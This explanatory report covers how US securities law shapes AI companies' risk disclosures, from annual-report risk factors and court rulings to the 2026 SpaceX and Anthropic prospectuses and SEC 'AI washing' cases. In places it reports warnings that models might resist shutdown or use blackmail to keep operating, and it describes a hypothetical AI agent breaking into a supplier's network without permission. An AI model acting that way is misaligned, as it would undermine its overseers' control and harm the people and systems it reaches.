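The largest AI companies mention harm to others. In its report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft warned that poor AI practices, by Microsoft or others, could harm individuals, customers or society. Alphabet, Google's parent company, acknowledged in its report for 2023 that unintended uses of its AI tools could damage human rights, privacy and employment.

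In both reports, the companies describe harm to outsiders as something that could lead to harm to themselves. Microsoft listed regulatory action, legal liability and damage to its brand, and Alphabet listed lawsuits, damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from regulators. The passages that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote from Meta's report for 2024 are narrower still. In them, Meta cautioned that AI might not benefit its business and that it might not have insight into or control over how third parties use the technology.

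This follows from Item 105, which requires a company to explain how a risk affects the company or its securities. In the earlier example, a model could cause $50 billion of harm, and its developer would pay $5 billion of that. The risk factor has to cover the $5 billion. The company may mention the other $45 billion, but it does not have to estimate that amount, say how likely the event is, or describe what its own tests have found. A reader cannot tell from the passages above whether Microsoft's models are safer than Alphabet's.

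### Why companies write long lists of warnings

The wording also reflects the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act gives companies a safe harbor, which is protection from private lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", such as a forecast that AI revenue will double. Investors generally cannot win damages over a failed forecast if the company labeled it as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. A practice note for lawyers in Lexis Practice Advisor explains that risk factors supply these cautionary statements.

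A company could lose the legal protection by leaving out a warning that would have added only one sentence to its report. Judges can reject boilerplate as not "meaningful", but a lawyer drafting the report cannot know which warning a judge will later look for, so it is safest to include them all. In a February 2026 speech, summarized in Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, Atkins called the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". When the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, it expected two or three pages, but the section is now one of the longest in the report.

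The safe harbor protects predictions but not statements about what has already happened. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, concern warnings that don't fit clearly into either category.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Alphabet had already warned in its risk factors that this could happen. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet stated that its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the flaw. A court held in 2021 that investors could sue, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

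The second ruling, in 2023, went further. Facebook had warned in its report for 2016 that outsiders might improperly obtain users' data and that this could hurt its business, but it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. Facebook argued that its warning was about damage to the business, which had not yet occurred. The majority thought the warning could still mislead investors because it presented the misuse of data as hypothetical. One judge disagreed on this point. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands in the Ninth Circuit. Courts elsewhere need not follow it, and the Sixth Circuit took a view more favorable to companies in an unpublished 2015 opinion.

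Both rulings came early in the cases, when judges assume that the investors' allegations are true. Neither court found that the company had committed fraud.

### A sentence that becomes misleading

Suppose a listed developer of AI agents writes in its February annual report, "Our agents could access computer systems without permission, which could harm our reputation." As far as the company knows, no agent has done this, so the sentence is an ordinary warning. In May an agent breaks into a supplier's network, and the company's engineers confirm it. In August the company repeats the sentence word for word in its quarterly report.

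The August sentence is likely to be misleading in the Ninth Circuit if the break-in is material, because "could" implies that no break-in has happened. The company's reputation is still intact because nobody outside knows about the break-in, but after the Facebook ruling that is probably no defense. Suppose a newspaper reports the break-in in October and the shares fall from $100 to $92. An investor who bought at $100 in September might recover up to $8 a share. The supplier gets nothing from this lawsuit, because its loss was the security of its network, not money on shares.

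The company could have avoided the problem by writing in August that an agent had broken into a system in May and that other agents might do the same. It could also have used vaguer words, such as "incidents of this kind have occurred and may occur again", which are accurate but don't show how serious the incident was.

A company that says nothing in its ordinary annual report about the behavior of its AI agents now runs less risk of a private lawsuit than one that describes the danger only partially. *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) concerned a company that stored fuel oil and had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, which threatened demand for its tanks. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue for a "pure omission" under the SEC's main antifraud rule on misleading statements. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading.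 The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out something Item 105 requires, and investors can still sue over omissions from the documents used to sell new shares.

These rules give companies a reason to mention every danger in general terms without describing any in detail. The hypothetical-risk rulings are the main pressure to be more specific. They make a company reread its old warnings after an incident, so someone has to tell its lawyers what happened.

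### Whether investors react

Research on risk factors in general suggests that investors use them. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and that investors took the disclosures into account when judging a company's risk. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices responded more strongly to reports whose risk factors named particular people, places, dates and amounts more often.

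Investors can be slow to react to disclosures, however. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that changed the wording of their reports tended to have poor returns in the following months, and that changes to the risk factors were especially predictive of returns. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out. Anyone could have found the changes by comparing two years' reports, but few people seem to have done so.

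There is less evidence on AI. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a summary of one study, reports that companies disclosing more AI risks had more volatile shares, and that option prices implied more volatility to come. Investors may have learned about the risks from the filings, but it is equally possible that companies in unsettled businesses have more to warn about.

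*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares sensitive to news about AI risk. The study sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of danger. Four types had enough coverage to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation had a reliable effect on returns. The shares most sensitive to misinformation news earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for other known risks.

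The peaks in the misinformation category came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so investors may have been responding to the prospect of regulation rather than to falsehoods. The category closest to safety researchers' concerns, failures of AI systems, did not yield a testable measure. Because the study uses newspaper coverage, it cannot show whether anyone reads the filings. But its results fit the idea that investors take an AI danger seriously when they expect a government to act on it.

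AI may also be making the disclosures less useful. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a summary by one of the researchers, describes an analysis of more than 5 million risk-factor sentences from 2019 to 2024. The number of sentences that appeared to be AI-generated rose 38% after ChatGPT's launch. The text became easier to read, but investors seemed to learn less from it when AI had written more of it.

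There is also little sign that naming the risk has changed how companies govern AI. If disclosing a risk makes companies manage it, a board that lists AI as a risk should put someone in charge of it. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) cites a review by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, which found that only 245 of more than 3,000 US companies, about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI. Some boards may oversee AI without saying so. Still, the Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while mentions of the risk multiplied.

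### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders who want more information than the risk factors provide can request it through a shareholder proposal. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in the materials it sends out before its annual meeting, and shareholders then vote on it. The vote is usually advisory.

The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, used the SEC's shareholder proposal rule in 2024 to ask several companies for a report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they followed. Apple and Disney asked the SEC's staff for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot, and the staff refused. The proposal failed at Apple and Netflix, but it won about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for a new subject. At Meta and Alphabet, such a proposal cannot pass without the founders' support because their shares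 carry extra votes.

The procedure may now disappear. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all requests like Apple's for the coming season of annual meetings, leaving companies to decide for themselves whether they could exclude a proposal. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reports that the agency moved to abolish the rule in September 2026. State law would then govern whether companies could exclude proposals. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* points out that no state requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, and that more than a dozen state treasurers have objected. Journalists would also lose a source, since a proposal often contains a complaint that the company's own report omits.

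### The dispute over AI-specific rules

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, whose recommendations do not bind the agency, voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The committee's reason was that companies' disclosures were too inconsistent for investors to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies would have to say what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report on how they use it. They would describe its material effects on internal operations and on consumers separately.

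Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), he said existing rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material. Commissioner Hester Peirce also saw no need for specific guidance, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025).

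Atkins has a reasonable case for relying on a general rule. Such a rule does not go out of date when the technology changes, and the number of companies naming AI as a risk rose about sevenfold in two years without an AI-specific rule. More instructions might only produce longer disclosures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but that researchers disagree about whether the quality of the disclosures improved.

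The committee complained that companies' AI disclosures were hard to compare, and more mentions of AI do not fix that. The general rule has led most large companies to mention AI, but not to use the same definitions or units. The disclosure mandates that worked in other industries mostly required common definitions and units. The committee's proposal would still have added little information about danger to the public, because it addressed companies that use AI more than those that build it and would not have required them to report incident counts or safety test results.

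The SEC has since moved toward requiring less disclosure. In January 2026 Atkins began a review of all of Regulation S-K, and in his February speech he suggested two ways to shorten overlong risk factors. One was a public list of dangers common to all businesses, which companies would no longer need to repeat. The other was a safe harbor for companies that don't disclose how a widely publicized event might affect them, if the event is of a kind likely to affect most companies. Either could remove some boilerplate. The second could also protect companies that say nothing about AI, if the SEC came to treat AI as something that affects every company.

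In May the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Mealey's *SEC Proposes Amendments To Allow Semiannual Reporting By Companies On New Forms* (2026). The case against Alphabet arose from two quarterly reports. With half-yearly reports, a company that discovered a flaw in March might not have to revisit its risk factors until the summer. The SEC (2026) also proposed in May to reduce what many companies must disclose but keep the full requirements for the largest, which include Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. A November proposal to amend Regulation S-K dealt with executives' pay (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*).

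The idea with the widest reach is a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit immaterial information that Regulation S-K would otherwise require. Several groups had suggested it before Atkins discussed it favorably in July, in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026). He defines material information as information that helps investors evaluate their financial returns. The overlay would hardly change Item 105, which already covers only material risks. But it could weaken any later rule that required AI developers to report every incident of a certain kind, as mine owners must report citations. An AI company worth $500 billion could leave out most incidents on the ground that none was large enough to affect its share price.

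## The SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses of 2026

AI warnings in annual reports are plentiful and vague, partly because companies face few consequences for vagueness. The prospectus that a company files on Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public gets closer official review and carries harsher liability, so it better shows how much securities law can make an AI developer disclose. Two developers went through this process in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had bought his AI company xAI in February, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic listed in November.

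### How an S-1 differs from an annual report

Item 105 governs the risk factors in both documents, but SEC staff review an S-1 before anyone can buy the shares. The company submits a confidential draft, the staff reply with questions and objections, and the company revises the document until it takes effect and sales can begin. The staff check whether the disclosure is clear and complete, but they do not verify that it is true. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

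The SEC staff reviewed SpaceX's prospectus more thoroughly than most. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counts 56 comments in the staff's first letter, against an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 initial public offerings (IPOs). The four rounds of comments led SpaceX to change its risk factors and its account of shareholders' rights, among other things. The staff also asked repeatedly why the company had left out its number of monthly users. Investors who bought in the IPO could not see these exchanges, because the SEC keeps the letters confidential for at least 20 business days after an S-1 takes effect. It released SpaceX's on July 13, a month after the listing.

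The bigger difference between an S-1 and an annual report is liability. An investor who sues over an annual report generally has to prove that the company misled people deliberately or recklessly. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 removes that burden for an S-1. If the document misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. The executives who signed it, the directors, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe its contents were true. The safe harbor for forecasts does not cover an IPO.

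If Anthropic had left a material safety incident out of its prospectus, and its shares, sold at $83, had fallen to $60 when the news emerged, someone who bought in the offering could recover up to $23 a share. Someone who later paid $97 on the stock exchange could also recover at most $23, because the statute measures the loss from the offering price. That buyer would also have to trace the shares to the offering. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that other news caused part of the fall. Because it raised about $81 billion, damages for a drop of that size could reach about $22 billion.

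This gives the banks a strong reason to ask hard questions before the sale, but it also affects the prospectus's wording. As with annual reports, lawyers have good reason to list every danger and to avoid reassuring statements, such as a claim that a particular safeguard works, because a court could later find them untrue. A long list of dangers is therefore poor evidence of candor.

### Grok in the SpaceX prospectus

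SpaceX published its S-1 on May 20. It had been private since 2002, so it had owed the public no annual reports, even as it grew. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes it as a $1.25 trillion company after its merger with xAI. The risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They covered launch failures, radio licenses and space debris as well as AI.

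Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a "Spicy" mode for generating images and an "Unhinged" mode for its voice. SpaceX told investors that such modes carry heightened risks, including explicit images of people without their consent, and could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and a backlash from users or advertisers. In the same passage, it said the modes give users more flexibility and announced no plan to withdraw them. A disclosure mandate permits a company to keep offering such features as long as it discloses their risks.

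SpaceX was more specific about investigations. It reported that authorities in the United States and abroad were examining allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children. It named an inquiry the Irish Data Protection Commission opened in February and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how several companies test chatbots that act as companions to children. It also warned that regulators might shut it out of some markets, and said this had already happened. Lawyers probably added that last statement because they knew the rulings on risks that companies present as hypothetical after they have occurred.

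A reader of these passages still cannot tell how often Grok produced such images, how many people complained, or whether any later safeguard worked.

WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reported that as of December SpaceX had set aside $530 million for litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualized images from Grok. Accounting rules require a reserve when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it, and auditors examine the estimate, so the reserve is firmer evidence than a risk factor. But only part of the money concerns Grok, and the whole sum is about 0.04% of a $1.25 trillion valuation, so an investor could believe every allegation about the images and still see almost no reason to pay less for the shares.

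### Complaints about what SpaceX left out

Before SpaceX published the S-1, a group of former AI-company employees and a new nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, wrote an open letter to prospective investors. They described "unpriced risks" at xAI, argued that its poor safety record could complicate the offering, and asked for its record of safety incidents. WIRED reported on the letter in an article that the advocacy group Encode reproduces. SpaceX and xAI did not respond to the magazine. The S-1's risk factor on Grok mentions investigations and lawsuits but gives no count of safety incidents, and Item 105 did not clearly require one.

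Some information about xAI's safety practices came out in court instead. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9, three days before the listing. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* recounts his claim that a co-founder rejected the safety measures he wanted, then fired him in September 2025, just before he was to brief the company's leaders on AI safety. These are only allegations, but they concern the subject of the open letter, which was what people inside xAI knew about its dangers and how they responded.

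The formal complaint to the SEC raised financial concerns. On June 16, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC also said SpaceX had omitted Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that SpaceX should have discussed whether xAI was still worth what the accounts implied, since the merger had valued it at $250 billion.

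SOC's letter came too late to affect the sale, which had raised $75 billion. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it could not itself sue under Section 11. The SEC declined to comment and has apparently announced no action since.

SpaceX did correct another omission before the sale. Musk posted on social media that Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX was less durable than people thought and guaranteed only 180 days of revenue. Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* recounts that investors noticed this was missing from the prospectus, and SpaceX added it. Investors could catch the omission because Musk had publicly contradicted the prospectus, and nobody doubted that revenue was material. Omitting a safety incident would probably have been harder to spot and easier to defend.

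Shareholders also have few ways to act on what they read. Class B shares, most of them Musk's, carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. In *Letter to SpaceX* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors (CII) objects that people who buy ordinary shares would have little or no voice, and criticizes limits on shareholders' lawsuits. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, writing for public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion, oppose reported plans to send shareholders' claims to private arbitration. Arbitrators usually hear cases one at a time and in private, so a misleading statement would cost the company less and fewer people would learn of it.

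### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, more than six times the 15-page threshold above which Item 105 requires a summary.

Some of the warnings are unusual for a company selling shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and on models that might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep operating. Anthropic's models now help to develop their successors, and the company cautioned that they could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate" and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate. It also doubted that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophe.

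Two Anthropic employees had been blunter the month before. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, though he thought current models posed little risk. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He considered its safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

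Nothing Anthropic wrote strictly contradicts them. Item 105 does not require probabilities, and "could" is accurate whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten. The difference between those numbers is most of what matters to a reader deciding how worried to be. Anthropic could reply that Hubinger's figure was one employee's judgment, that no accepted method exists for checking it, and that a number in a prospectus would look more reliable than it is.

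Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the S-1 closely, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of misaligned models as mostly prosaic, and understates what it would give up for safety. The sentence on existential risk supports him, because it describes what advanced AI systems might do if people misused them or allowed them too much autonomy, but doesn't mention the developers who build them.

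The State of AI gives Anthropic more credit. It argues that the company had talked about extinction for years at little risk to itself, and that such talk was even useful as marketing, whereas a risk factor is a statement to investors under legal liability. But a company faces much more liability for omitting a warning than for overstating one, so listing extinction in an S-1 also carried little risk. Anthropic would have risked more by giving a probability, reporting the results of a worrying test on a named model, or committing to stop at some threshold, since investors could hold the company to any of these.

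### From harm to humanity to harm to the business

Securities law partly explains the flat tone that Mowshowitz dislikes. Under Item 105, a company has to describe a danger to the public as lost revenue, damages or the cost of complying with new rules. Anthropic warned that its models could develop faster than its safeguards, then added that this "could adversely affect our business", as Boston 25 News reports. The S-1 also presents other dangers as risks to the business.

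| Danger to other people | How it reaches Anthropic's shareholders |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safeguards | Incidents, intervention by regulators, loss of reputation |
| Criminals or authoritarian rulers misuse a model | Harm to the company if its safeguards fail |
| A competitor's model causes a serious incident | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, public backlash, sweeping regulation |
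| An AI catastrophe leads to claims against Anthropic | Liability beyond what insurers can cover |
| Data centers use scarce land, water and power | New requirements or charges |

The warning about competitors is the most revealing because it shows that Anthropic's shareholders could lose money if another company is careless, however careful Anthropic is. They therefore have a financial interest in rules that bind every developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for such rules.

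Disclosure to investors leaves out harm that the company would never have to pay for. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At $10 million per death, roughly the value US agencies use when weighing safety rules, that would compensate for about 13,000 deaths. If a catastrophe killed a million people, the company would be bankrupt and the victims' families would bear nearly all of the loss.

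### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's S-1 gave more information about who controls the company than about the dangers of AI. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects, as well as its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. How far such a purpose binds a company depends on who can enforce it, and the details of the share structure help to show who can.

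| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

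Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many new Class A shares Anthropic sells. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide a general shareholder vote even if every other shareholder disagrees. These votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose.

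The Long-Term Benefit Trust looks more like an outside check than any other part of Anthropic's structure. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused.

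Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees can overrule it by voting together. If he is right, the Trust works as a check only while the people it is meant to restrain accept it.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes replacing the board slower. The paper also reports that Anthropic qualifies for an exemption from some Nasdaq rules because the Trust controls most board seats. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

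Delaware law leaves the balance between profit and purpose largely to the directors' judgment. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail to weigh the two, but a person injured by an AI model has no such right. Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The purpose thus allows but does not require Anthropic's leaders to put safety ahead of profit, and it gives them a defense against shareholders who object.

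This disclosure was useful for purpose reform because a reader of Anthropic's mission statement could easily have assumed that the Trust had the last word. However, publicity did not change the arrangement. The founders had 50.1% of the vote in both the draft that reporters saw in September and the revised prospectus.

### What the share price shows

Buyers of either company's shares cannot outvote the people in charge, so investors who want more caution must rely mostly on the share price. Alarm over the 93 pages of risks might have forced Anthropic to lower its offering price, but it sold the shares at $83, above the range it had marketed, and they closed at $97.17 on November 19, the first day of trading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* calls the offering the largest IPO on record. The price briefly fell below $83 on November 24, according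 to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

Strong demand does not prove that investors ignored the warnings. They may have valued the shares lower because of the risks and still found them attractive, and no one can observe what shares in a safer Anthropic would have sold for. Anthropic had also discussed the dangers publicly for years, so investors had probably formed a view of them long before they could read the S-1.

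A lower share price would at least hurt the people who make the decisions. Each founder held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, so a $10 fall would cut the value of each founder's stake by about $2.4 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the personal incentive but may not remove it, since a founder can still care about what the gift will fund.

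On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, which might suggest that investors reward caution.

MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated alert, classes the delay as bad news but lists two other items that could have lifted the shares. An analyst estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that same day, so funds that copy the indexes had to buy the shares.

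To isolate the effect of the delay, a researcher would subtract that day's movement in the stock market and other AI shares, then compare the remainder with the normal daily swings in Anthropic's price. But the shares had traded for only six days before November 30, too few to establish what was normal, and their 17% gain on the first day was larger than the November 30 move. The supply of shares was also limited because many insiders could not yet sell, and limited supply tends to exaggerate price movements. Up to 303 million more shares can come onto the market when that restriction ends on December 15.

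The same total is consistent with very different effects of the delay. If the index funds' buying added 12 percentage points and the revenue estimate added 6, the delay subtracted about 2. If they added only 5 and 3, the delay added about 8. The shares slipped the following day, which could mean that the index funds had pushed the price up temporarily, or only that some investors were taking profits.

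The day's trading shows that any fall the delay caused was too small to outweigh the good news. This matters somewhat because AI companies often argue that competition makes it too damaging to slow down. But the delay was only six weeks, and investors might react differently to a year-long pause.

There is also no sign that shareholders asked for the delay. The delay came weeks after the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and amid growing public alarm about AI. It went somewhat further than Mowshowitz expected, since he had understood from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The prospectus may have made the delay easier, because Anthropic had told buyers there that it might postpone opportunities for the sake of its purpose, and they could hardly claim to have been misled when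 it did.

### Whether a share price can reflect extinction

Even perfectly informed investors would have trouble pricing the worst danger in Anthropic's S-1, which is that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz makes this point by noting that the company's shares and bonds would "perform identically" if that happened.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct within a year, and that if it survives, an Anthropic share will be worth $110 and a government bond $105. The expected payoffs are 0.9 × $110 = $99 for the share and 0.9 × $105 = $94.50 for the bond. The share's expected payoff is about 5% higher than the bond's, just as it would be with no risk of extinction, so an investor who comes to fear extinction has no financial reason to switch from the share to the bond.

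Betting against a developer's shares does not protect an investor from human extinction either, because nobody would be left to collect. Selling the shares does not make the investor safer, since someone else buys them and the company carries on. Widespread fear of extinction might lead people to spend more and save less, which would lower the price of most assets, but it would not particularly lower the share price of the developer with the most dangerous models. Before the share sale, investors expected Anthropic to be valued at about $1.5 trillion. That figure is an estimate of its profits in the futures where people are alive to receive them, and investors can infer very little from it about how likely those futures are.

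Investors can price smaller disasters, though, because the stock market and the government would still exist afterwards. The Straits Times notes that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of an AI incident that brings in regulation and cuts Anthropic's value by 40%. On a value of $1.5 trillion, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1.5 trillion, or $12 billion a year. A precaution that reduced the chance to 1.5% would cut that loss by $3 billion a year, so shareholders should support it if it costs less. This fits the evidence from newspaper coverage that investors respond to an AI danger when they expect a government to act on it.

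| Event | Anthropic's shares | Other assets | Effect on the share price beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident leads to strict regulation | Fall | Little change | Falls as the risk grows |
| A disaster costs more than Anthropic can pay | Become worthless | Some fall | Falls as the risk grows, but ignores damage beyond the company's value |
| Extinction | Become worthless | Become worthless | None relative to other assets |

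The $3 billion is an upper limit on what Anthropic alone can justify, because part of the 2% comes from other developers' models, which it does not control. More fundamentally, the reply works only for precautions that also help with smaller disasters. Better security against model theft and tests of whether a model resists shutdown probably do. Research on how to control systems far more capable than today's may help only in the worst case, and shareholders who consider only their returns would see it as a pure cost.

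## SEC enforcement against exaggerated AI claims

Investors can price AI's smaller dangers only if companies tell them the truth. The SEC punishes companies that mislead investors, using antifraud rules decades older than the current AI industry. Since 2024 it has applied them to AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. Nearly all of the cases concern what the AI can do, but the rules don't preclude a case about safety.

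### What the SEC has to prove

The SEC relies mainly on two provisions. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, together with the agency's Rule 10b-5, prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to people who offer or sell securities. Under both, the SEC has to show that a statement was false, or was misleading because of what it left out, and that the misstatement or omission was material. Unlike investors who sue, it doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

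Rule 10b-5 also requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless about the truth. Section 17(a)(2), which covers raising money through a material misstatement, requires only negligence, so a company can violate it by repeating a claim that it believed but should have checked.

Both provisions require what a company tells investors to be accurate, whether in a filing, a press release or a sales pitch. They are not disclosure mandates, because they do not oblige a company to say anything about AI. They also cover private companies, so OpenAI could face a fraud charge over something it told its investors even though it files no annual report.

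### Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto and Nate

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". It had no such AI, according to the SEC (2024). Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

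In January 2025 the SEC brought a case over exaggerated AI claims against Presto Automation, apparently its first against a listed company, as noted in *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Until September 2022 every unit in commercial use ran on another company's speech recognition, although Presto called it "our technology". Presto then introduced its own version and told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that workers in places such as the Philippines and India had entered every order this version took. A more advanced version still needed workers for about 70% of orders.

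Presto also reported that its system completed at least 95% of orders without intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Its executives knew this could mislead people. One complained in January 2023 that investors were hearing about the system's accuracy without learning that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

The SEC charged Presto under the negligence provision and faulted it for having no process to ensure its filings were accurate. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for their accuracy. A listed AI developer could face the same charge if its engineers learned something that belonged in its reports and had no way to pass it to the people who wrote them.

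Presto had raised $65 million in two private offerings during the period, but it paid no fine. The SEC took its poor finances into account, and Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares five months before the order. Presto had responded to the investigation much earlier, telling investors about its supplier and its human workers between October and December 2023.

The case against Nate, a private startup with a shopping app, is the most serious of the four. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by saying that AI completed purchases without human involvement, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Prosecutors said the true automation rate was effectively zero because contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that Saniger allegedly restricted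 access to the company's automation figures and prioritized investors' orders so they would go smoothly.

The SEC wants Saniger to repay money, pay penalties and be banned from running public companies. In a parallel criminal case, he faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, his was the first AI-disclosure case heading for trial instead of a settlement, so no court had yet tested the limits of the SEC's approach. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was set for November.

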